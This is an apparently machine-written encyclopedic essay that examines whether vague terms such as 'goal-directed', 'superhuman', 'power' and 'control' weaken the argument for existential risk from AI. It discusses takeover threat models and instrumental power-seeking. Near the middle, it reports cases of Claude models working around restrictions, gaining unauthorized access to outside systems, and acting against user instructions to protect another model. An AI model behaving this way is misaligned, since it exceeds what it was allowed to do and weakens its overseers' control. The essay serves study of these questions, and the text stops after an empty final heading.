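# The vagueness objection to the argument for existential risk from AI

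## Grace's argument and the complaint about its terms

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI systems bring about human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about it often argue that AI systems more capable than humans will pursue goals, that those goals will be bad for us, and that the systems will be able to get their way. The vagueness objection is that the main words in this argument, such as "goal-directed", "superhuman" and "control", are too imprecise to support its conclusion.

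Much of the complaint goes back to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a blog post by Katja Grace (2022), the founder of the research group AI Impacts. Grace wrote out the argument as she had met it in "countless conversations" and various reading, then listed the gaps she saw in it. What she calls a gap may well be fillable, but she writes, "I just don't know what goes in it."

### The three steps

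The basic argument begins with the claim that if superhuman AI systems are built, any given one is likely to be "goal-directed". Goal-directed behavior is useful, so it has economic value. Machine-learning training may also produce goal-directed systems unintentionally. Finally, "coherence arguments" hold that an agent whose preferences conflict has reason to revise them until it acts on one consistent scoring of outcomes. If these arguments are right, a system that is somewhat goal-directed may become more goal-directed.

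Grace next claims that these systems will probably have goals whose achievement would be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to give a machine human goals, and goals that differ from ours tend to conflict with ours sharply. One reason is that almost any goal gives a system grounds to control resources (instrumental convergence). Another is that human value may be "fragile", so that pursuing goals slightly different from ours would produce a future worth almost nothing. Harmful goals that are useful for a while, however, are easy to find. Grace's example is "maximize company revenue", which might serve the company until the system had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. Even if developers had an acceptable goal, they know of no way to give it to a system.

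The last step goes from bad goals to a bad future. If most goal-directed superhuman systems have bad goals, they could take control of the future from humans. This might happen fast, if a system designs overwhelmingly powerful technology or improves itself in a runaway cycle (an "intelligence explosion"), or slowly, as AI systems use their greater intelligence to accumulate power and resources.

The argument works only if its terms keep the same meaning from one step to the next. "Goal-directed," for example, has to mean the same thing in the first step, where the evidence concerns markets and training methods, as in the second, where the evidence concerns a drive to acquire resources.

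### Four faults under one name

People call a word or claim "vague" for at least four reasons, and the right fix depends on which one they mean.

Philosophers mostly call a word vague when it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 meters tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. No further investigation will settle the matter, even measuring his height to the millimeter. Anyone may stipulate a cut-off, but that departs a little from what "tall" ordinarily means.

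A word can also be ambiguous, which means it has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does. Ambiguity can occur without borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives "bat" as a term that is ambiguous but not obviously vague, and "is bald" as one that looks vague but not ambiguous. A speaker can easily resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended.

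A vague term undermines an argument when its meaning shifts between premises, which is the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: children ought not to work, and everybody is somebody's child, so nobody ought to work. Each premise sounds plausible, but "child" means a young person in the first and an offspring in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

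Finally, a statement can be called vague because nobody has measured the quantities involved. A traveler who has neither weighed a suitcase nor looked up the airline's limit might say, "It might be too heavy." This is vague in the everyday sense, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists a "vague estimate", the product of an imprecise measurement, among the word's ordinary uses. But both numbers exist, and weighing the suitcase and checking the ticket would settle the question. The man of 1.8 meters is a different case, because the question of whether he is "tall" is itself incomplete.

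### Which fault, and where

In Part A of the post, on goal-directedness, Grace calls it "a vague concept" and then describes a possible equivocation. Economic pressure, training and coherence arguments may each favor some kind of goal-directedness, but it is unclear to her that this is the kind that implies "a zealous drive to control the universe". One well-defined kind, utility maximization, would be enough for the argument, because always taking the action with the highest expected value under a fixed scoring of outcomes makes a large class of goals deadly. But a system can push fairly reliably toward an outcome without being a maximizer (Grace sketches several sorts), and these considerations might support nothing more than that.

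Grace says only that it is unclear whether the meaning stays fixed. She also thinks coherence arguments probably do favor something close to utility maximization, so her doubt is mainly about the economic reason, where she sees incentives on both sides. A buyer who cannot state exactly what they want has good cause to avoid a system that relentlessly pursues the stated version.

The next complaint in Part A is that "ambiguously strong forces" for goal-directedness must meet "an ambiguously high bar". "Ambiguous" here means uncertain, rather than having two meanings. As in the suitcase example, the pressures toward goal-directedness have some finite strength, and disaster requires some amount of goal-directedness (a rock has too little, and a utility maximizer, we may suppose, has enough). Grace says there is "an empirical answer" both to how strong the pressures are and to how much goal-directedness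 disaster requires. Her point is that we can conclude very little from a pressure in the right direction until somebody finds out how fast it acts and how far it has to go.

Most of her points about imprecision in Parts B and C take the same form. An AI's values need not match ours perfectly, since humans differ among themselves, but "how close is 'close enough' is not known". The total amount of new cognitive labor matters too. AI systems that together slightly outdid the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, and systems worth a million present-day civilizations probably could, but the argument does not specify where between these we should expect to be. "Human level capability" differs slightly because the standard itself changes. An AI artist that would have been much faster than a human of 2015 might be hardly faster than a human of late 2022 equipped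 with AI art tools. The term lacks a comparison class, as "tall" does when we don't specify the group we are comparing someone with.

A reader might fairly object that not all of this vagueness comes from missing numbers, and Grace's post supports the objection. The suitcase is easy to weigh because everyone already agrees on what weight is, but measuring how far an AI's values lie from ours first requires a scale. In a footnote, Grace describes the divergence as lying in "a poorly specified multi-dimensional space". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes a similar point about "intelligent", which leaves open which qualities count and how to combine them.

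The passage headed "Key concepts are vague" comes near the end of Part C and runs to a few sentences. It names "control", "power" and "alignment with human values". Grace claims that control is "somewhat hard to pin down" and that the argument seems to assume it is zero-sum, when in fact one party can gain control without another losing the same amount. She also says that people in AI safety dispute what an aligned entity would be, and that she does not know the details of the dispute. This point about alignment is a complaint that the term has several competing meanings. The point about zero-sum control is hardly about vagueness, since the assumption could be mistaken even if everyone agreed on a definition of control. Grace develops neither point and says that she won't go into them.

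For each gap, Grace sketches a world in which the gap turns out to matter. In the world for this gap, people think harder and realize that their concerns were confused, and things go fine in ways that look obvious afterward. Grace compares it to the "population bomb", the twentieth-century fear that population growth would outrun the food supply and bring mass famine. There was a compelling abstract argument, but the reality "didn't fit the abstractions well enough to play out as predicted". This is an odd example of vagueness, since "population" and "famine" are fairly clear terms and the forecast failed largely because harvests rose and birth rates fell. The case does show that a tidy argument can leave out the factors that decide the outcome. That is a fair warning about the basic argument too, but sharper definitions would not address it.

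### How far Grace takes it

Grace does not take the complaint about terms very far. She guesses that the conceptual problems with control, power and alignment are "resolvable in a way that doesn't endanger the argument", though she adds that she doesn't know. She concludes that enough of the uncertainties in the whole case might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

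A few months later she was blunter about the missing numbers. In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter *Future Matters*, Grace said that the argument "needs to be more quantitative in almost every part of it" and that the pressures toward agency were "kind of hazy". Nor did she think that numbers alone would do: even with a figure for the strength of economic incentives, it would not be clear what follows from it. She suggested starting from the whole pile of new cognitive labor, asking what fraction of it will go to pursuing goals, and then what fraction of that will go to goals humans would prefer to avoid. (She also praised Joseph Carlsmith for having written out the case much more elaborately than she had.)

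When asked for her probability of doom from AI, Grace gave about 7%. She had reached it by putting numbers on different parts of the arguments and combining them, and she worried that the figure had since anchored her intuitions. The number is open to doubt, but calculating it made sense only if she thought the terms were clear enough to support a probability.

A critic could make a stronger claim than any in Grace's post, that imprecise terms stop the basic argument from making its conclusion probable at all. That claim needs a further premise, that no single way of making the terms precise leaves all three steps plausible together. Grace gives reasons to check whether this is so, but she does not claim to have checked. She does guess at the result for the concepts in the "Key concepts" passage, and her guess favors the argument.

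### The rewrite on the AI Impacts wiki

Grace had meant the post as a step toward reference pages on the arguments for AI risk and their counterarguments. One of those pages is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, which Grace wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart and which was last edited in September 2024. It aims to give the argument in a strong form, and several of its changes to the argument bear directly on the imprecision.

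| | Grace, 2022 | AI Impacts, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | Somewhat more capable than the most capable human | Matches or beats every human at "approximately all tasks" and is "substantially better" at some |
| Goal-directed | No single definition | Systematically choosing actions that make some states of the world more probable than others |
| Reach of the first step | "Any given system" | "At least some" systems |
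| Badness of the goals | About as bad as an empty universe | As bad as human extinction |
| Efforts to prevent the outcome | Not specified | Assumes no further special action against the risk |

These are real improvements, though "approximately" and "substantially" have borderline cases of their own. The definition of goal-directedness is deliberately weak. According to a footnote, it covers humans, whose choices do not fit any consistent utility function. The footnote cites the Allais paradox, in which people choose between gambles in ways that no fixed scoring of outcomes can reproduce. The weak definition makes the first step easier to accept but the second harder to prove, since the second step now requires that systems no more consistent than we are would still have catastrophic goals.

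Grace, Young and Hart concede that goal-directedness is still "a vague and poorly understood concept". They write that it is unclear whether the economically valuable kind of goal-directedness is the kind that zealously optimizes. Their example is the horse, which is weakly agentic without being zealous, and is plausibly worth much more than a horse that zealously optimized for something. The AI Impacts wiki's separate page on the question, *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, was a stub that same month.

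Changing "any given" to "at least some" fixes one problem but creates a small new one. The third step in the rewrite begins "if most superhuman AI systems have bad goals", but the first two steps now show only that some do. This doesn't affect the fast route to catastrophe, which needs only one sufficiently capable system. The gradual route, in which AI systems collectively come to hold most of the power, needs an extra claim about how many of them are goal-directed.

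The three begin their list of counterarguments by writing that whether the argument goes through is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". They mean that the answer depends on amounts, such as how much badly motivated AI there is, how much smarter it is than its rivals, and how easily it can cause destruction. This seems right for those items, and it turns a complaint about words into a request for measurements. It works less well for goal-directedness, which they also say is poorly understood, because one can't measure how much there is of something without a settled idea of what to count. The list has no entry for control, power or alignment, although the argument's third step is still that AI systems would "sufficiently control the future".

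Elsewhere on the wiki, vagueness alone counts as an objection. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* includes the argument that AI will have large impacts and that large impacts bring large risks. The objection listed there is that "large impacts" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the claim is true in the relevant sense. Electricity production also has large impacts, but nobody treats power companies as an existential risk. Grace and her co-authors don't dismiss the argument from competent agents as too vague. They call it "suggestive but not watertight". They say that if all three steps hold, superhuman AI will by default probably lead to a future as bad as extinction. They are unsure how likely the steps are, but each seems to them to have substantial probability, so they describe the probability of the conclusion only as "non-negligible".

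## What "goal-directed" has to mean

Step one of the basic argument concerns the kind of goal-directedness that markets and training favor, and step two concerns the kind that makes most goals dangerous. Grace suspects that these are different kinds, based on a comparison of machines that all have goals in some sense.

### From thermostats to maximizers

Grace's spectrum runs from a thermostat to a utility maximizer. A thermostat with a better algorithm is a little further along than a basic one, and one that also works the windows is further still. A system much further along keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. A utility maximizer is dangerous with a great many goals because almost any resource is of some use to it. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to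 be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if energy is scarce, each has a reason to take it from the other.

No physical machine can be a perfect maximizer, since always finding the best action would take an impossible amount of computation. Everything that pushes toward a goal, including people, is therefore what Grace calls a "pseudo-agent". She thinks humans are enough like maximizers to be alarming, so the fact that a system is a pseudo-agent isn't reassuring by itself. Her case rests on "weak pseudo-agents", which greatly raise the chance of some outcome but act even less like maximizers than people do. For instance, they might not search for new ways to bring the outcome about or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently.

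Grace's main example is a machine built from a huge number of IF-THEN rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough rules, it could reliably tidy a house or run somebody's social media. But no part of it searches for ways to get a tidy house, so we shouldn't expect it to find a strange new way, or to cope well in a house unlike those its rules cover. It also has no rule that leads it to think about improving itself. Grace guessed in 2022 that machine learning produced something closer to this machine than to a maximizer, though she added that present systems "aren't the concern".

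Grace doubts that the pressure described by coherence arguments always moves such systems to the coherent end of the spectrum. Imagine an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace thinks such failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

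On Grace's account, goal-directedness gives a buyer automated strategy. The buyer states an objective and the system works out what to do, whereas a tool needs a person to work that out and ask for each step. A weak pseudo-agent does some of this, and a maximizer does more of it but with more unwanted side effects. Grace expects the market to settle on more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. If she is right, the economic evidence in step one supports only a weak kind of goal-directedness, while step two needs something much closer to the strict kind.

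### Defining the term by behavior

In October 2022 the AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered Grace by defining a system as goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whatever goes on inside it. This definition leaves out utility maximization. It covers even an AI that only gives advice, because if people carry out its plans, the people and the AI together count as one goal-directed system. Step one is then easy to defend, since people want to achieve things and so will build systems that achieve them.

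Jenner and Treutlein's argument for step two depends on how hard the objective is. They grant that a weak pseudo-agent could safely drive a car. But people will also want things that nobody can now do, such as preventing all diseases, and competition will make familiar objectives harder. Winning an election, for example, is harder once the other party has an AI system placing its advertisements. They argue that a system that reliably does what all of humanity cannot do must "almost tautologically" use new and strange methods, and that most such methods will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Safe methods should exist too, but nobody knows how to make a system keep to them when the objective is hard enough.

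This removes the equivocation that Grace described, since the word now has the same meaning in both steps. It also weakens the IF-THEN machine as a counterexample, because anyone who wrote rules for preventing all diseases would already have to know how to do it. A training process might discover rules that nobody knew, but then the rules would contain the strange routes. However, being goal-directed no longer makes a system dangerous, since even a thermostat meets the definition, so the argument for danger now depends entirely on the word "difficult".

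"Difficult" is open to the same complaint, because tasks can be difficult for different reasons. Chess is difficult because it takes so much calculation. A chess program reliably beats every human player, which no human can do, and it finds moves that grandmasters think strange, but it does this only by moving pieces on the board. Preventing all diseases might also be difficult because of the calculation involved, or it might be difficult because it takes laboratories, money and the cooperation of millions of people. Strange routes to the goal would involve acquiring resources and manipulating people only in the second case. The near-tautology therefore establishes that the routes will be new, but leaves open whether they will be dangerous. To argue that they will be, Jenner and Treutlein rely on experience. Training present-day systems to achieve objectives routinely has unintended side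 effects, and they expect these to get worse as the objectives demand more capability.

They also have to say how difficult an objective must be for their claim to hold. They discuss the objective of preventing anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and their impression is that any plan for achieving it would be catastrophic by default. They admit that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions rather than on crisp quantitative arguments" and that disagreement about it could be an important crux. Their reply thus avoids a possible change of meaning but leaves the threshold of difficulty unknown. This strengthens the argument, because a change of meaning would make it invalid, while an unknown threshold only makes one of its premises uncertain.

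### Replacing the word

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a broader charge in 2024, that much of the case for expecting AI accidents consists of "subtle word games". One of his examples was "reward". In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training process uses to strengthen some behaviors and weaken others, but in ordinary English a reward is something you want. Ajeya Cotra had argued in 2022 that ordinary training methods would probably lead to an AI takeover. Turner thought she relied on the word "reward" when predicting what a trained system would pursue. Without it, he said, it is harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals as likely.

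Another researcher replied that Cotra's argument would be just as good with "reward" replaced throughout by "thing that resulted in reinforcement in an online RL context". The same researcher agreed that suggestive terms are bad, but thought this was poor evidence that the case for risk depends on them. Turner was not persuaded. Whoever is right about Cotra, a good test for any loaded word is to write out its intended meaning in neutral language and check whether the premises still look true.

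If "goal-directed" in the basic argument means only "fairly reliably brings about some outcome", step one is close to certain. Step two becomes the claim that the outcomes superhuman systems reliably bring about will mostly be as bad as an empty universe. There is little reason to believe this without a further premise about difficulty, since a superhuman system that tidies houses, for example, could meet the definition.

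If "goal-directed" instead means "always takes the action that scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes", step two looks much more plausible, at least for rankings that give weight to the distant future. (Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time accumulating resources.) But step one is then false, because no physical system fits that description. So on these two readings, the argument has a real gap, which the vagueness of "goal-directed" made hard to see.

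The argument works better with a definition from the middle of the spectrum. Suppose "goal-directed" means "searches for ways to bring about an outcome, including ways its makers did not foresee, and keeps searching when the obvious way fails". Step one is plausible, since this is much of what a buyer wants when handing over a hard task. Step two is also plausible, though less so than for a maximizer. Such a system has some tendency to take resources and get around restrictions, and how far it goes depends on how widely it searches and what other goals it has. It doesn't need perfectly consistent preferences, any more than the humans covered by the AI Impacts definition do. The argument can therefore be made without the word "goal-directed", but step two now needs evidence about how strong this tendency is.

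### Measuring it

Evidence about degree requires a measure. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built one on an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we may credit a system with goals to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behavior. They start from a candidate utility function, meaning a scoring of outcomes that the system might be pursuing. For each average score a system could attain, they take the most random behavior that attains it, so that clumsy pursuit of a goal still counts as pursuit. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts what the system does, and ask how much better it predicts than random choice would. For a single decision among *n* options,

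score = average of [ log(probability the best model gives the actual choice) − log(1/*n*) ].

Their example is a mouse that can turn left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 90% of the time, the best model gives that choice a probability of 90%. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.33, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for random guessing. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

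| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row follows from the definition, though it looks like a mistake. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese is as predictable as one that always runs toward it, and neither is likely to be doing so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest adding a minus sign for readers who object to this result.

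A more serious limitation for the basic argument is that the score covers only the options somebody has written into the model. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly would also score 0.69 on each decision, the highest score possible. It would score differently from Grace's mining magnate only in a model that included buying mines. The maximum also rises with the size of the problem (ten choices among four moves can score up to 13.9), so no single score can serve as the threshold above which a system becomes dangerous.

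In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further, arguing that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system and cannot be an objective property of the system. At least one of their counterexamples does little to support this. In it, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing the goal. But MacDermott and colleagues' definition gives this case a score of zero, because assuming the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than random guessing.

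The point about granularity is harder to answer. A dash across the grid fits the goal of eating this piece of cheese, of eating any cheese, or of not being hungry. These goals would produce the same behavior in the grid but different behavior in a grocery store. This matters a great deal for step two, because "make Walmart profitable" and "make Walmart profitable by any means" may lead to the same actions on every ordinary day.

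Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The test covered only very small networks and raw weights, and they accept that measures of goal-directedness can still be useful tools. The argument for risk also doesn't depend on identifying what a system "really" wants. A model that reliably predicted the system's behavior would be enough, but it would have to do so in untested situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior.

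Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square on a text map, one move at a time. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls of varying density. The agent's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference. When the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went toward it. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

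A wrong move can mean that an agent is not pursuing the goal, or that it is pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. To tell which, Arghal and colleagues trained classifiers to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these would match by chance, since the agent has only four moves to choose from, and the reconstruction identified only about 70% of squares correctly. The team also found no simple way to change the agent's moves by editing its internal activity, so they have not shown that the agent acts on the map they decoded. Still, the result suggests that poor performance understates how goal-directed a system is. The detour to the useless key suggests that a system can also pursue a goal competently while other associations divert it, as they would a pseudo-agent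 but not a maximizer.

### The agents of 2026

In 2022, Grace sketched a possible future in which demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators, which transform an input in some known way and do not try to bring about an outcome in the world. She thought we might see this if the pressures toward goal-directedness turned out to be too weak. The market has since gone the other way, and AI companies now sell "agents". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that there is no widely accepted definition of an agent. It quotes OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which emphasizes that the language model directs its own processes and use of tools. Both definitions describe the automated strategy that Grace said buyers would pay for, without requiring a fixed ranking of outcomes.

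Another of her sketches has held up better. In it, AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic and try to make Walmart profitable, but they have no plan for the universe and "rarely do anything shocking". The last part is now in some doubt. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which its model Claude acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody intended. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form and reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee. In most cases, it could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and thought that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases.

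These cases were minor, but they are evidence against the IF-THEN machine as a picture of current AI. Claude found routes that its developers had not planned, which Grace expected a weak pseudo-agent not to do. The cases also complicate Jenner and Treutlein's account. Claude was doing ordinary tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms, and it looked for an unintended route when it met an obstacle. It did not need an objective beyond humanity's reach to do so. "Difficult" may therefore be the wrong word for what matters, and the threshold for strange behavior may be much lower than Jenner and Treutlein suggested. The cases provide little evidence about the threshold for catastrophic behavior, though.

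They also fall well short of the strict sense. In September 2026 Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security exercises. The company concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task and had reasoned in a biased way about whether the targets were real. It found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to stop. A maximizer of almost any goal would have had reasons to hide what it was doing. (A sufficiently capable one might also have hidden it successfully, so the absence of evidence is worth less than it would be for a simpler machine.)

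In simulated deployments, Anthropic has found models acting on motivations of their own against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model or to steer a human coworker. If that also happens outside simulations, a system's instructions don't reliably predict what it will pursue. But sometimes protecting another model requires far less than ranking all outcomes consistently and always acting on that ranking.

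The agents of 2026 are goal-directed in the weak sense, and many also meet the middle description, because they look for unforeseen routes when the obvious one fails. Nobody has shown that any of them is goal-directed in the strict sense. A defender of the basic argument can now cite real systems in support of step one, but then has to use the middle description in step two as well. Step two then has to rest on how far a persistent but inconsistent system would go, and the defender cannot just assume that conclusions about a utility maximizer apply to it.

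## What "superhuman", "power" and "control" have to mean

In the third step of the basic argument, AI systems more capable than humans take control of the future. Grace defined such systems as "somewhat more capable than the most capable human". The definition leaves open which tasks count and how large a gap "somewhat" means.

### Dropping the threshold

The systems of 2026 show why the choice of tasks matters. In October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus that had been open since 1991. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. So AI has proved a theorem that no mathematician had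 managed to prove, yet one of the strongest public models does worse than a professional on most of these projects. Whether that makes AI superhuman depends on how we weigh the tasks, which more testing can't settle. An average over all tasks wouldn't help much either, because the argument concerns the particular abilities that let a system gain power and keep it.

Grace also doubts that a single human is the right standard. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because he benefits from knowledge that other people have built up and shared, and from an economy that coordinates millions of them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann on the staff, so we shouldn't expect a system slightly cleverer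 than one person to outdo an effort on that scale. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so these advantages may not favor humans in the end. Still, beating the most capable human is a poor test of whether a system could beat humanity.

In their reply to Grace, Jenner and Treutlein argue that people will keep building more capable systems, and that at some point these will be able to disempower humanity. They don't have to say where "superhuman" begins, just as someone can predict that a rising river will flood a town without defining "high water".

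The argument about AI holds only if systems can become powerful enough to disempower humanity and people fail to prevent it. Jenner and Treutlein assume that such systems are technically feasible. They accept that people won't knowingly build a disastrous system, but they think people could do so by mistake. A slow decline might go unnoticed, or safety methods might work up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail.

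One reader objected that people will also get better at controlling AI and will use some AI systems to keep others in check. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat the same empire. But no single soldier today can take over the world, because everyone else has modern weapons too. One reply was that AI would probably improve faster than people's ability to deal with it, and that much depends on how well AI can help with oversight, which nobody yet knows.

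Dropping the threshold is an improvement, but if the systems that matter are defined as those able to disempower humanity, the claim that they could take control is trivially true. The open questions are then whether anyone will build such systems and what "disempower" means.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The argument still has to say what these systems have more of. The usual answer is intelligence, and the clearest charge of equivocation concerns that word. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises:

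- **The singularity claim:** superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- **The orthogonality thesis:** any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk has two premises, the singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They say this objection is more than a complaint about undefined terms. The singularity claim relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an intellect that far exceeds ours in virtually every domain. This is general intelligence, and humans, who have it, can reflect on their goals and revise them. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

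They argue that neither meaning of "intelligence" supports both premises. If it means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop, so a superintelligent machine should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim looks doubtful. A chess program can beat any human, but it can't reason about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone switches it off.

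Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program that can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find the line between the two thoughts arbitrary, and ask why a system that can widen its view enough to reach the first would not reach the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would have to judge any alternative by its present goal. A system whose goal is more paperclips would judge a switch to caring about ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy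 every paperclip it found unless the system changed its goal, and offered a huge number of paperclips if it did. Changing would then be the best way to get paperclips.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program, he says, could consider any thought that we can, but more intelligence makes a system less likely to accept some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" just means "wins more games of Go", then it is also false that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal.

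This defense would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. He also admits that his defense is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable final goal.

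Häggström is more convincing than Müller and Cannon on the charge of equivocation. The line they call arbitrary separates thoughts about how to win from thoughts about whether winning matters. A system can get much better at working out how to win without coming to care less about winning, so "intelligence" can keep one meaning throughout. However, his account best fits a strictly goal-directed system. He suggests that humans change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what their final goals are. Today's inconsistent AI agents may be similar, in which case reflection might change their goals, for better or worse.

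The orthogonality thesis also doesn't establish Grace's second step by itself. The thesis is that a highly intelligent system *could* have bad goals, which is enough to conclude that there is a "risk" in Häggström's sense of any probability above zero (he estimates around 10% for the next hundred years). In Grace's version, the goals will *probably* be bad, which needs a further argument.

### When options can be ranked by power

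The further argument is usually instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would all seek power. We can use this claim to predict something about an agent whose goals we don't know only if we define "power" without reference to those goals. Tarsney (2025) offers four such definitions in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, all based on the idea that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes.

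Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and represents our ignorance of its goals by drawing them at random. The draw isn't biased toward any outcome and can produce any pattern of preferences, but the agent will almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. Tarsney then asks whether such an agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power.

Suppose the possible outcomes are *x*, *y* and *z*. One option lets the agent pick any of the three later on, and another lets it pick only *x* or *y*. The wider option includes everything the narrower one offers and more, so it gives more power by Tarsney's simplest definition, "inclusion". If the agent has a single favorite outcome, there is a one-in-three chance that it is *z*, in which case the agent takes the wider option. Otherwise both options are equally good and it picks one at random. The probability that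 it takes the wider option is therefore

1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Here an agent is more likely to choose the option that gives it more power, but it isn't certain to. Under a stricter definition, an option gives more power only if it expands what the agent can do in every respect, as extra money or computing power might. An agent with random goals will almost surely choose such an option.

Inclusion cannot rank an option that keeps *x* and *y* open against one that keeps *y* and *z* open, because neither includes the other. Under a broader definition, "permuted inclusion", we can relabel the outcomes before comparing the options. Swapping *x* and *z* turns one option into the other, so they give equal power, and an agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either.

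Some pairs can't be ranked even in this way. Tarsney's example works with any number of outcomes from three upward. With three, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other two with equal chances. The alternative lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. The better option depends on what sort of goals the agent has:

| The agent's goals | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
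|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome is worth 0, the others 1) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please (one outcome is worth 1, the others 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that fears a single outcome wants to rule it out, while an agent that hopes for a single outcome wants to make it more likely. Tarsney uses this difference to prove that no definition of power can both rank every pair of options and predict which of the two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

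This limits what instrumental convergence can predict, since most real choices open some possibilities and close others. The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be better for a maximizer, whatever it wants, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining overwhelming power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have rivals and seeking power requires sacrifices. Instrumental convergence therefore supports the fast route to catastrophe better than the gradual one.

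### From useful power to catastrophe

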